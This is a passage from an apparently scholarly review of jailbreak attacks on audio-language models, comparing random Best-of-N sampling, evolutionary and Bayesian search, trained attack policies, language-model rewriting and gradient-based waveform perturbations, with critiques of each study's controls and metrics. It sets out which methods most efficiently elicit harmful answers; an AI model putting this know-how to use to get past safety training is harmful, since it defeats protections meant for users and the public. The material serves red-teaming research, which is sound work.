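In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. He defines each request's barrier as the negative logarithm of its average chance of success, and assumes that these barriers follow a normal distribution. Very hard requests are then rarer than the beta model implies, and the curve gradually steepens as $N$ grows. Biroli tested this on five open text models, mostly by adding random noise to each model's internal representation of the prompt. Parameters fitted with up to 100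 variants per prompt predicted the results with 10,000.

A steepening curve would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were often too low. Their own explanation is that their method assigned zero chance of success to every request that had not yet succeeded. Giving those requests a small chance improved the text forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it made the forecast for Gemini 1.5 Pro with images 26 points too high. Forecasts well beyond the tested budget therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the requests that have not yet succeeded.

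### Twenty attempts on ten open models

Feng and colleagues made far fewer attempts per request in their May 2026 comparison of ten open models. They ran Best-of-N with 20 candidates per request, once over manners of speaking, including translations, and once over ordinary waveform edits. The table shows their results without any defence and the average time per request, including preparing the audio and judging the answers. The last column divides this time by the success rate.

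| Attack | Attempts | Success rate | Time per request | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 s | 47 s |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 s | 32 s |
| Manner of speaking | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 s | 163 s |
| Waveform edits | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 s | 262 s |

An attacker who wants as many harmful answers as possible, and doesn't care which requests they answer, would do best with narrative framing. Even plain speech takes less time per success than either search over sounds. An attacker with one particular request may still need a search, because plain speech works mostly on easy requests and doesn't help with hard ones.

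Feng and colleagues similarly call narrative framing the most practical of the quick wording attacks and treat the search over ways of speaking as a test of worst-case robustness. An attacker could have tried six different stories per request in the time that search took.

Both searches spent most of their time preparing audio. Synthesising the 20 manners of speaking took 43.5 seconds, and editing the 20 waveforms took 33.2 seconds. The models' answering time looks surprisingly low. One plain request took 2.3 seconds to answer, so 20 should take about 47 seconds. The waveform search averaged only 18 seconds, even though it failed on 78% of requests and must have used all 20 attempts on those. Perhaps the software saved time by reusing work between similar inputs. The timings are good enough to rank the attacks, but they don't show what an attack would cost on a commercial service.

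Better wording can also reduce the number of random attempts needed. Hughes and colleagues added a spoken introduction, found by a separate search, to each request and then applied random edits to the whole recording. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N alone took 6,000 attempts to reach a 59.1% success rate, while the combined attack took 31. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because when the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds is small, doubling it raises the overall chance of success about as much as doubling the number of attempts $N$.

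### What variation adds to retrying

A Best-of-N attack changes the audio and also gives the model many chances to give a harmful answer. To separate these two effects, researchers need to submit the unchanged request as many times as the attack submits variants, with the same model settings and judge.

Drawing a new variant for each attempt beats resubmitting the original recording only if the variants have a higher chance of success on average. Suppose one variant in ten has a 5% chance of success and the other nine have none, so the average is 0.5%. An attacker who draws a new variant for each of 500 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. If the unchanged recording also has a 0.5% chance, submitting it 500 times succeeds just as often. Drawing new variants does protect the attacker from repeating a useless one. An attacker who picks one variant at random and submits it 500 times succeeds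 only about 10% of the time, because nine variants in ten can never work.

As a control for audio, Hughes and colleagues submitted each unchanged recording 500 times. Best-of-N with 500 attempts had 3 times the control's success rate on GPT-4o and 4.75 times on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the edits evidently contributed a great deal. Since Best-of-N reached 71% and 59% after 7,200 attempts, the unchanged recordings cannot have succeeded on more than about 24% and 12% of the requests in 500 attempts.

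The size of that contribution is uncertain for two reasons. First, if the Best-of-N rates came from reshuffling the longer runs, they are somewhat too high at 500 attempts. The paper reports that the number of attempts needed for success was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If that holds for GPT-4o's audio, reshuffling would add about 7 points to a true rate of about 50%, which is only a small part of the threefold difference. Second, the control stopped at 500 attempts, so the headline results at 7,200 have no control with the same number of attempts.

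In a second test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Hughes and colleagues kept the edits constant over 480 attempts. The success rate still rose, but much more slowly than with fresh random edits. They also ran Best-of-N with the randomness of the model's answers set to the minimum. This reduced success more for audio than for text or images, which suggests that the audio attack relied more than the others on chance variation in the answers. They suspect that the models filter incoming audio heavily, which reduces the effect of the edits.

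Neither JALMBench nor the acoustic interference study resubmitted unchanged requests as a control. Nguyen et al. and Chouldechova et al. did so for text models, and success rates rose sharply.

Feng and colleagues do not report the control either, but it matters less in their experiment because their 20 candidates always included the unchanged request, and repeating it with greedy decoding would have changed little. If a product chooses its words partly at random, the unchanged request has a new chance of succeeding on every attempt, so the edits might have a smaller advantage over retrying than in this experiment.

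Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of attempts can require different amounts of computation, so comparing them is not always fair. An unchanged recording needs no further preparation, so at Feng and colleagues' speeds, the 74.8 seconds spent on 20 manners of speaking would allow about 24 attempts with the original. An attacker limited by time would therefore compare the 20 manners of speaking with 24 attempts on the original, or with 20 if limited by queries.

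Because variants take time to prepare, an attacker might save time by submitting each one more than once. Biroli models an attack with $N$ variants and $M$ answers per variant. If only the total number of answers matters, using a new variant every time is at least as good as repeating an old one. But when computation also counts, he finds that asking for several answers per variant can be more efficient. This might apply to speech, since making the variants took over half the time in both of Feng and colleagues' searches, but Biroli tested only text models.

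### Whether a successful sound works again

Hughes and colleagues took the recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash and resubmitted each one 200 times. The recordings produced a harmful answer in a mean of 15% of attempts, but the median was only about 2%, because a minority worked often enough to raise the mean.

Low replay rates are partly a result of stopping at the first success. If every variant of a request has a 1% chance of working, the first one to work will work again only 1% of the time. The recordings with high replay rates could be unusually effective, or their requests could succeed with almost any sound.

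Small changes to the recordings help separate these explanations. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same edits cut the replay rate to about a tenth, and adding polite words at the beginning and end cut it from 14.57% to 2.45%. The requests were the same, so easy requests cannot explain the drop, and some of the original recordings must have worked better than close variants. Even regenerating a recording with the same edits lowered the rate to 9.66%. The new file sounded identical, but the editing software had introduced tiny random differences in more than half of its sample values.

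The same edits rarely worked on other requests. Of the 480 random combinations, none broke more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. This is about what chance would produce if all the combinations were equally good. With an average success rate of 1.2%, the best of 480 should break about six or seven of 159 requests, or roughly 4%. A more systematic search for combinations that work on many requests reached only 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. Random edits of this kind therefore seem a poor basis for a library of sounds, though other kinds of sound may be more reusable.

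A low replay rate shouldn't reassure developers much, because a jailbreaker who already has the harmful answer doesn't need the sound to work again. It can also make a safety update look more effective than it is. If a developer saves the successful recordings and plays each one once to the updated model, about 85% will fail even if the update changed nothing. Playing every recording many times to both the old and new models would avoid this mistake. Running a new random search on each model would show whether other sounds still work.

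The sensitivity to small changes also makes it harder to improve on random search. In these tests, slightly adjusting a sound that worked usually made it worse, so Hughes and colleagues expect methods that refine a sound step by step to struggle. They tried an evolutionary algorithm that adjusted the edits according to how many requests in a batch succeeded, but its results showed no upward trend. They suspect that a more informative score, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, might have guided the search better.

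## Black-box search guided by the model's answers

A guided search scores every answer and uses the scores to decide what to try next, whereas a Best-of-N attack only rules out its failed attempts. Neither needs access to the model's weights. Published attacks on audio-language models generate the next candidate by recombining the best sounds so far, using a statistical model of past scores, using a network trained to pick sounds, or having a language model rewrite the request.

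### When feedback helps

Feedback is useful only if failed attempts get different scores. If nearly every answer is the same flat refusal, nearly every candidate gets the lowest score, and the search has no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose one candidate in 200 draws anything other than a refusal. The chance that a starting group of 20 contains at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$$

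or about 10%. Until one turns up, the guided search is just random sampling with extra computation.

Candidates that resemble a high-scoring one must also tend to score well themselves. Let $\mu$ be the average score of randomly drawn candidates and $\mu_p$ the average score of the ones the search selects. New candidates made from the selected ones will have an average score of

$$\mu + h(\mu_p - \mu)$$

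where $h$ is the share of the advantage that carries over. (Animal breeders use the same formula to predict the offspring of selected parents.) If the high scores were mostly luck, or if small changes to a sound destroy whatever made it work, $h$ is close to zero and the new candidates are no better than random ones. Hughes and colleagues seem to have run into this problem with their evolutionary algorithm, since slight changes to a successful recording usually made it much less effective.

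A more detailed score can distinguish between refusals, but it has to measure progress towards a harmful answer. A search that rewards answers for sounding less like refusals may find answers that are merely off topic.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, selects the best, combines them into new ones and occasionally makes random changes. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues used this method to make a network for recognising short spoken commands output a word they chose. The network gave every possible word a probability, so the search could measure even slight progress towards the chosen word. A chat assistant usually returns only an answer, so a judge model has to score it.

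This example uses ten invented candidates that differ in one setting, which ranges from 0 to 10. A judge has scored the model's answer to each candidate from 1 to 10.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The average score is 3.3. The search keeps the top half (E, F, G, H and I), whose average score is 5.0, and draws random pairs from it. Each pair produces a child whose settings are the average of its parents' settings, and one child also mutates.

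| Parents | Child's setting | Child's score |
|---|---|---|
| G and H | 5.0 | 7 |
| H and I | 6.0 | 6 |
| F and G | 4.0 | 5 |
| E and F | 3.25 | 4 |
| F and I | 5.0, which mutates to 9.0 | 2 |

The children average 4.8, compared with 3.3 for the original ten, so $h$ is $1.5/1.7$, or about 0.88. The children replace the bottom half of the population, and the process repeats. The mutation failed here, but without mutations the search could never reach a setting of 9.0, because averaging two parents gives a value between theirs. If all ten candidates had scored 1, the search would have picked parents arbitrarily and gained nothing.

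Zhang and Lin (2025), in *ERIS*, applied this method to background noise. They made the first population by mixing each of 100 spoken requests from JailbreakBench with noises from a library of 33 everyday kinds. In every generation, they drew two parents at random from the top half and blended their recordings. They then added a small amount of another noise from the library to some of the children. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the search stopped when an answer got a 5.

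Both parents contain the same spoken request, so blending them preserves the words and combines the noises. After several generations, a candidate may contain many noises, each fainter than at the start, so the search soon moves from testing individual noises to testing dense mixtures. Zhang and Lin say the results pass as natural speech with harmless background noise to both people and safety filters, but they report no listening test and no test against a filter.

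### The 95% average in the ERIS study

ERIS succeeded on an average of 95% of the requests across four open models. The table compares it with the two audio attacks that Zhang and Lin ran as baselines.

| Model | ERIS | Best-of-N | One word spelled aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA (2024) | 94% | 48% | 10% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 (2025) | 95% | 59% | 15% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 91% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen-Audio (2023) | 100% | 75% | 38% |
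| Average | 95% | 51% | 16% |

Zhang and Lin take ERIS's 44-point lead over Best-of-N as evidence for the evolutionary strategy, but the lead may come partly from the sounds ERIS uses. ERIS mixes in noises from its own library, while the Best-of-N baseline applies random edits. The noises might have done better than the edits even if an attacker had chosen them at random.

Zhang and Lin report no control search that draws random mixtures from the same 33 noises and makes as many attempts as ERIS. Such a search might do very well. If every random mixture had a 3% chance of success on every request, 100 draws would succeed on 95% of the requests. With a 9.5% chance, 30 draws would be enough for the same result. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the control would need more draws. But Zhang and Lin give neither the size of the population nor the number of generations, so readers can't tell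 how many attempts ERIS made.

They also don't report the number of attempts for Best-of-N. Hughes and colleagues reached 87% on DiVA with 7,200 attempts, although with different requests and recordings, so the 48% here may partly reflect a small number of attempts. The table also has no row for the plain spoken requests, so it is unclear how much of the 95% the models would have answered without any noise.

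GPT-4o both guided the search and scored the result, so the 95% success rate may include harmless answers that it overrated. Counting answers rated 4 as successes is less of a concern, because the average rating of 4.74 implies that at least 79% of the requests got a 5. Replaying each final recording several times and having a different judge score the answers would test both the scores and how reliably the recordings work.

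Zhang and Lin also conclude that each model is especially sensitive to certain noises, because those noises appear most often in successful recordings. These counts are hard to interpret because once a mixture scores well, all its noises pass to its descendants, including any that contributed nothing. Testing each noise alone, the same number of times, would identify the effective ones.

### Bayesian optimisation

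Bayesian optimisation suits searches in which each trial is slow or costly. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the past trials and uses it to estimate quickly how untried settings would score. A selection rule then uses the surrogate to choose the next trial, balancing exploiting the settings that look best so far against exploring those about which little is known.

The benchmark AJailBench, from *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), uses a version that compares where good and bad trials lie. It divides the past trials into a small good group and a larger bad group, estimates how densely each group covers the possible settings, and looks for the setting $x$ with the highest ratio

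$$\frac{l(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $l$ is the density of the good trials and $g$ that of the bad ones.

The ten invented candidates from the evolutionary example illustrate one step. The best three (F, G and H) count as good and the other seven as bad, and the settings are divided into five equal ranges. Adding 1 to every count prevents an untested range from getting a density of zero. In each range, $l$ is therefore the number of good trials plus 1, divided by 8, and $g$ is the number of bad trials plus 1, divided by 12.

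| Range of settings | Good trials | Bad trials | $l$ | $g$ | $l/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 3 | 1/8 | 4/12 | 0.375 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 2/8 | 3/12 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/12 | 4.5 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 3/12 | 0.5 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1.5 |

The next trial goes in the range from 4 to 6, which exploits the results of earlier trials. The untested range from 8 to 10 ranks second, ahead of every range with a bad trial. If three more trials between 4 and 6 all scored badly, the ratio there would fall to about 1.4 and the ratio for the untested range would rise to about 1.9, so the search would explore the untested range next.

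AJailBench uses smooth curves instead of the five ranges. It starts with ten roughly random trials, then at each step samples 24 settings from the good curve and tries the one with the highest ratio. Only the best tenth of the trials count as good, so after the first ten trials the good curve is based on about one result. The early steps are therefore probably not much better informed than random ones.

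The design of the settings may also limit what the surrogate can learn. One number determines which combination of seven kinds of edit to apply, and another determines their strength. A surrogate predicts similar results for nearby numbers, which is reasonable for strength but less so for combinations. If the combinations were numbered in binary, for example, 63 and 64 would be neighbours with no edits in common.

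The search minimises the similarity between the model's answer and the closest match in a set of standard refusals. This gives a graded score even when the model never complies, since some refusals are closer to the standard ones than others. The table shows results before and after the search by two measures. One checks answers against a list of refusal phrases, and the other uses GPT-4o to decide whether an answer violates policy.

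| Model | No refusal phrase: before | No refusal phrase: after | Policy violation: before | Policy violation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN (2023) | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA (2024) | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

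The search reduced refusals on all five models, as intended, but it also reduced policy violations on all five. The answers also became less relevant to the request. The search seems to have succeeded at the wrong goal, because an answer that misunderstands the request is unlike a refusal and therefore scores well. *Audio Jailbreak*, however, interprets the results as a significant loss of safety.

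Even the increase in the first measure is uncertain, because the paper gives different success rates for the unedited recordings elsewhere, including 55.2% for Qwen2-Audio and 75.2% for DiVA. If those figures are right, the search lowered the success rate on both models.

Poor intelligibility may explain some of these results. The study limited the edits by setting a minimum similarity between transcripts of the original and edited recordings. It took this minimum from a listening test in which most recordings became hard to understand after 13 rounds of added noise, using the average similarity at that point. The search used at most ten rounds, and people checked the recordings, but the minimum still comes from speech that listeners could barely follow.

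### Learned policies

A policy is a network that takes in a request and chooses a sound for it. It uses feedback mostly during training, when it learns which choices led to high scores on earlier requests. The attacker can then apply it to a new request without repeating the search. This can work only if similar sounds work for requests that the network processes similarly.

Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *StyleBreak* (2026), trained a policy to choose among 70 speaking styles, which combine seven emotions, five ages and two genders. In a preliminary test on Qwen2-Audio, the most effective style varied by request, so a policy should beat a fixed ranking. They trained the policy on 200 requests from AdvBench and tested it on another 50.

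According to the extended version, *StyleBreak* (2025), the network has a shared part that processes the request and separate outputs for emotion, age and gender. Training gives more weight to choices that earned a higher reward. Separate outputs make the network smaller, but they cannot easily represent when an emotion works only in a particular kind of voice.

StyleBreak is the only guided attack in this section with a direct comparison to random choice. Each row of the table adds one component to the attack, and every attack had three queries per request.

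| Attack | Qwen2-Audio (2024) | Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | MERaLiON (2024) | Ultravox (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Emotional rewording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Rewording, random styles | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewording, styles chosen by the policy | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

On average, the policy raised the success rate from 19.2% to 26.9%. It added about 13 percentage points on each of the two Qwen models, but only 2 to 3 points on MERaLiON and Ultravox. This is fairly good evidence that learning from feedback can help and that the benefit depends on the model.

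The three queries do not include those used to train the network. Trying all 70 styles on the 200 training requests would take 14,000 queries, though the network could learn from fewer. An attacker might therefore do better by trying a few more styles at random, unless they had many requests to send. A plot of success against the number of random styles tried would show how many attempts the network saves.

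The reward also affects what the policy learns. One of its several measures is whether the answer avoids refusal phrases. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the full attack avoided a refusal in 86.8% of cases, but only 22.2% of the answers complied with the request according to a trained classifier, and only 7.6% violated policy according to a Llama Guard model. On Ultravox, Li and colleagues observed many replies that agreed to help without providing anything harmful.

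*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) combines a trained policy with feedback during the attack. The policy, called the controller, is a language model based on Qwen3-32B. It writes a text question that looks harmless by itself, along with either words for a synthesiser to speak or a description of a sound to generate. The audio supplies the context that makes the request harmful, so a system that checks only the text would miss it.

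He and colleagues made 2,000 training cases and had a judge model, MD-Judge, score the answers. They trained the controller to reproduce the cases that scored well, and then to prefer the better of two cases for the same or a similar goal. During an attack, MD-Judge also reports why an attempt failed. The target may have misheard the sound, described it without answering the question, or refused. The controller uses this report to revise its next attempt, up to 30 times.

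The reason an attempt failed gives the controller more information than a single score. If the target misheard a sound, the controller can make that sound clearer, even though the attempt scored no better than a refusal. This partly solves the problem of scores that don't show what to change next, at least when attempts fail for different reasons.

A different judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the final answer from only the attempt that the search had selected, and the controller never received its verdict. An attempt counted as a success only if the text question looked harmless, the target recognised the audio correctly, and the target gave a harmful answer based on that audio. The table shows the results on 520 AdvBench requests, none of which appeared in the training cases.

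| Model | Success rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 87.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 71.5% | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio (2025) | 68.1% | 12.5 |
| GPT-Audio (2025) | 75.4% | 11.4 |

The separate judge makes these rates more credible than those of ERIS. The near-perfect rate at which the text questions passed as harmless is less impressive, because Llama Guard 3 also screened the questions during the search and rejected those it classified as unsafe. The comparison with other attacks is also weak. The baselines were fixed sets of recordings from AJailBench and JALMBench, which could not be revised after a failed attempt and were not designed for a test that requires a harmless-looking text question.

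Revision seems to make a large difference. Without it, success rates on the three open models were between 23% and 30%. With up to 30 revisions they were between 68% and 88%, with most of the gain in the first ten. He and colleagues argue that the controller does more than sample additional attempts, but they did not test a controller that makes 30 fresh attempts without seeing the feedback. If a quarter of the requests succeed at once and each later attempt has an independent 5% chance on the rest, 30 more attempts would bring the total to

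$$1 - 0.75 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 0.84$$

without any learning. The true chance for fresh attempts is unknown, and it probably varies a great deal between requests.

In another test, on attacks with environmental sounds, they kept the text question and the description of the sound the same and generated the sound up to 16 times. The success rate rose from 70% to 95% on Audio Flamingo 3, from 59% to 96% on Qwen2-Audio and from 49% to 85% on MiMo-Audio. No feedback guided the new clips, so this was a small random search. These attacks had already been through the main search, so the gains are not directly comparable with those from revision. Still, the gains make a random control even more important.

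### Rewriting by a language model

An ordinary language model can also guide a search without special training, as in the black-box attack in *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024). A language model rewrites the harmful request, a synthesiser reads it aloud, and a judge scores the target's answer. The language model then uses the judge's feedback to write another version. The search runs for up to 30 queries. The paper also uses the name AdvWave for a second attack, which computes perturbations from a model's weights.

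Kang and colleagues note that a genetic algorithm or a trained policy could do the rewriting instead, but they found a language model sufficient. A language model has an advantage over methods that only compare scores because it has already learned much about how people phrase requests. It can also produce a completely different wording after a refusal, whereas an evolutionary search can only recombine or randomly change the wordings it already has.

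They tested the attack on the speech interface of GPT-4o (2024) with spoken versions of HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in eleven categories.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Text attack (AutoDAN) read aloud | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| AdvWave, black-box | 89.1% | 99.4% |

A judge model normally counts fewer successes than a check for refusal phrases. It did for the first two attacks, but for AdvWave the judge gave a success rate about 10 points higher. Some answers may have begun with an apology and then complied. The search may also have found wordings whose answers the judge tends to overrate. Reading the answers that contained a refusal phrase would help show which explanation is right.

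The search changes only the words, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of sound, and a text version of the same model might have been just as vulnerable. Sending the final wordings as text could show what speech adds. The comparison with AutoDAN is also uneven, because that attack was developed on a different model and could not adapt to GPT-4o's answers.

### Comparing query counts

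In the acoustic interference study, Wang and colleagues collected the number of queries that different attacks use for each request.

| Attack | Queries per request |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 600 |
| AdvWave | 31 |
| Ranked library of sounds | About 12 |

The order is plausible, but the numbers measure different things. Best-of-N's 600 is the number of variants that Peng and colleagues made for each request. AdvWave's 31 looks like a maximum, the first attempt plus up to 30 revisions. The ranked library's figure is an average that includes requests on which the attack succeeded early. The library's maximum is over 30, counting the tries without sound, so by that measure it has no advantage over AdvWave.

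The difference between an average and a maximum can be large. If every attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attacker stops after the first success or after $K$ attempts, the average number of queries is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $K = 31$, this comes to 11.6. The same attack could therefore appear in the table as either 31 or 12.

These counts leave out the queries an attacker uses beforehand to build a library or train a policy. ARENA reports attempts rather than queries. Each attempt takes two queries, one asking the target to identify the audio and one asking the actual question, so its 9 to 13 attempts correspond to roughly 18 to 25 queries. Calls to a judge or a rewriting model also cost money, but the target's provider cannot observe them, so they don't increase the risk of detection.

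Success rates are even harder to compare because, as Feng and colleagues point out, studies of audio jailbreaks often use different models, prompts, attack budgets and evaluation criteria. Four of the guided attacks were tried on Qwen2-Audio, with success rates from 30.5% to 91%.

| Attack | Requests | What counts as success | Attempts per request | Success on Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIS | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 | Not stated | 91% |
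| ARENA | 520 from AdvBench | Harmless-looking text and a harmful answer, according to Llama Guard 3 | Up to 30 revisions | 71.5% |
| AJailBench | 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud | No refusal phrase | Not stated | 52.6% |
| StyleBreak | 50 from AdvBench | Trained classifier finds a direct answer | 3 | 30.5% |

The results don't show that ERIS has the best selection rule or StyleBreak the worst, because the test conditions differed. StyleBreak made only three attempts, and ARENA had to satisfy an extra condition on its text. AJailBench started with requests that were already jailbreaks, and two thirds of the answers to them violated policy before the search began. A different judge or budget could also easily change the order.

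Researchers could compare selection rules fairly by giving each one the same requests, target, query limit and separate judge. They could then plot each rule's success rate after every query next to the curve for random draws from the same candidates. Feedback is worth using only if guided search reaches the same success rate in fewer queries than random draws, counting any queries used for preparation.

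## Gradient search when the model's weights are available

An attacker who has a model's weights can use standard software to work backwards from the model's output to the waveform and compute a gradient. For each amplitude value in the waveform, the gradient gives the rate at which the attacker's score would change if that value rose slightly. A single gradient therefore gives a direction for changing all 16,000 values in a second of speech, whereas a black-box query returns one answer about one candidate sound.

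### Bounded perturbations

A judge's verdict of harmful or harmless changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers instead pick a target text $y$, usually just the opening words of a compliant answer, and measure how unlikely the model is to produce it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\log P(y \mid x+\delta,\, c)$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $c$ is the rest of the input, such as the user's typed instructions. The attack then solves

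$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far any amplitude value may move. The usual method, projected gradient descent, shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Very small changes can work because there are so many of them. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction, the loss falls by roughly

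$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for value $i$. Suppose that amplitudes run from −1 to 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and the entries have an average size of 0.05. Over one second of audio the loss falls by about 0.8, which makes the target text 2.2 times as likely. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing on average, because its helpful and unhelpful changes would mostly cancel.

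Gradient search is older than speech-enabled language models. According to *I am bad*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that a perturbation to an arbitrary recording could make a speech recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. CommanderSong (2018) hid such perturbations in songs. SpeechGuard (2024) applied projected gradient descent to language models with speech input, but it needed a new perturbation for every request.

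An attack on a speech recogniser has to control the whole transcript, whereas a jailbreak usually fixes only the first few words of the answer and relies on the model to keep complying. But the model may agree to help and then refuse or ramble, so a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, and a judge still has to score the result.

### Discrete tokens and AdvWave

Models that turn speech into discrete tokens interrupt the gradient. Suppose three clusters have their centres at 1, 2 and 3 on a single scale, and a slice of audio has the value 2.2. The model assigns it to the nearest cluster, which gives token 2. Raising the value to 2.3 or 2.4 does not change the token, so the gradient is zero. The token changes to 3 just past 2.5, but the gradient does not show that this change is near.

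Kang and colleagues designed the white-box form of AdvWave to avoid this problem by splitting the search in two at the rounding step. The first stage ignores the waveform and searches for a sequence of tokens that would make the target text likely. The second searches for a waveform that the encoder will convert into those tokens. Gradients work in the second stage because it measures the distance to the cluster centres, which changes smoothly. In the example, an attacker who wants token 3 can measure that 2.3 is closer to 3 than 2.2 is.

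They also adapted the target text to each model and request, after finding that a single fixed opening was a poor target because models begin their answers in different ways. The table shows success rates on the 520 AdvBench requests, as scored by a judge model. The last column gives AdvWave's stealth score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Plain speech | Best text attack read aloud | AdvWave | Stealth score |
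|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT (2023) | 5.3% | 17.0% | 60.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 1.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-Omni (2024) | 52.3% | 54.6% | 75.1% | 0.70 |

AdvWave beat the text attacks on all three models, but only SpeechGPT uses discrete tokens, so the table contains just one real test of the two-stage method. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can optimise the waveform directly when a model has no tokenisation step.

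The stealth score averages the relative loudness of the added noise, the similarity of the spectrograms (charts of frequency over time) before and after, and human ratings of whether the audio seemed like a deliberate attack. AdvWave adds a short noise after the unchanged spoken request, using a classifier to make the noise more like an everyday sound such as a car horn. Its average score of 0.71 is well above the 0.27 to 0.47 for the text attacks read aloud.

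Kang and colleagues conclude that people cannot distinguish the result from natural sound, but the score cannot establish this. An untouched recording gets 1.0, and two spectrograms with zero similarity still get half the maximum on the component that compares spectrograms. The paper also does not report the human ratings separately in its main results. A listener would still hear the harmful request before the noise, as the AUDIOJAILBREAK study points out. This would expose an attack on someone else, though it hardly matters to a jailbreaker acting alone.

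AudioHijack handles discrete tokens differently. The model processes the real, rounded token as usual, but the gradient calculation treats it as a weighted blend of all possible tokens. Because the blend changes smoothly, it provides an approximate gradient. With this method, Chen and colleagues succeeded about as well on the discrete models GLM-4-Voice (2024) and VITA-Audio (2025) as on continuous ones. On SpeechGPT, success rates were only 15% to 42%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. They attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker far fewer options than the more than 16,300 in the other two. Discrete tokens may therefore protect a model only when they are coarse, though SpeechGPT differs from newer models in many other ways.

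Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) note in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* that the code that prepares audio for a model often doesn't support gradients, which is another obstacle to gradient search. They rewrote some of this code in a library that does support them and avoided models whose obstacles were harder to remove. Developers can't rely on this obstacle as a defence, since an attacker has to rewrite the code only once.

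### One perturbation for many requests

A perturbation fitted to a single request may depend on that request's exact words. To make it universal, the attacker lowers the average loss over $K$ requests $q_1,\dots,q_K$, each with its own target text $y_k$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log P(y_k \mid x+\delta,\, q_k)$$

A change that helps with one request and hurts with the others brings little benefit, so the search favours changes that help with most of them.

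The averaging made a large difference in the AUDIOJAILBREAK experiments. Chen and colleagues (a different team from AudioHijack's) made a sound to play after an unknown user finishes speaking. A sound fitted to one user request on Qwen-Audio (2023) almost never worked on others, but one fitted using five requests in each step of the search succeeded at least 73% of the time on new requests.

*I am bad* left the text request empty during the search. It altered recordings to make SALMONN-7B (2023) more likely to produce any of 66 derogatory sentences, then paired the recordings with harmful written requests that the model normally refused. The best recordings reached a success rate of 65% on the category of requests closest to those sentences. Some also worked on quite different categories. The model still answered simple reasoning questions well.

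The study also tested a one-second burst of noise designed to play before other recordings. Each test fitted the noise to four recordings and tried it on a fifth, with success rates from 20.0% to 36.7%. A burst fitted to all five and played alone reached 40%. Each rate seems to cover 60 requests, so the gap between 36.7% and 40% is only two requests.

Tightening the limit on the perturbation did not consistently weaken the attack. The best recording with an inaudible perturbation succeeded on 55% of the requests. This was unusually high among 178 experiments, and perturbations with a limit on amplitude averaged 17.7%. Random noise with no optimisation reached 8%, so the typical gain from the search was much smaller than the gain in the best results.

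People mostly heard meaningless noise in the altered recordings, but the speech recogniser Whisper often transcribed it as hostile speech in the first person. In the transcripts of one altered piece of music, the speaker called himself a bigot. A child's question about the highest mountain gradually became a statement about human hate. The study concludes that the strongest perturbations work by encoding toxic speech.

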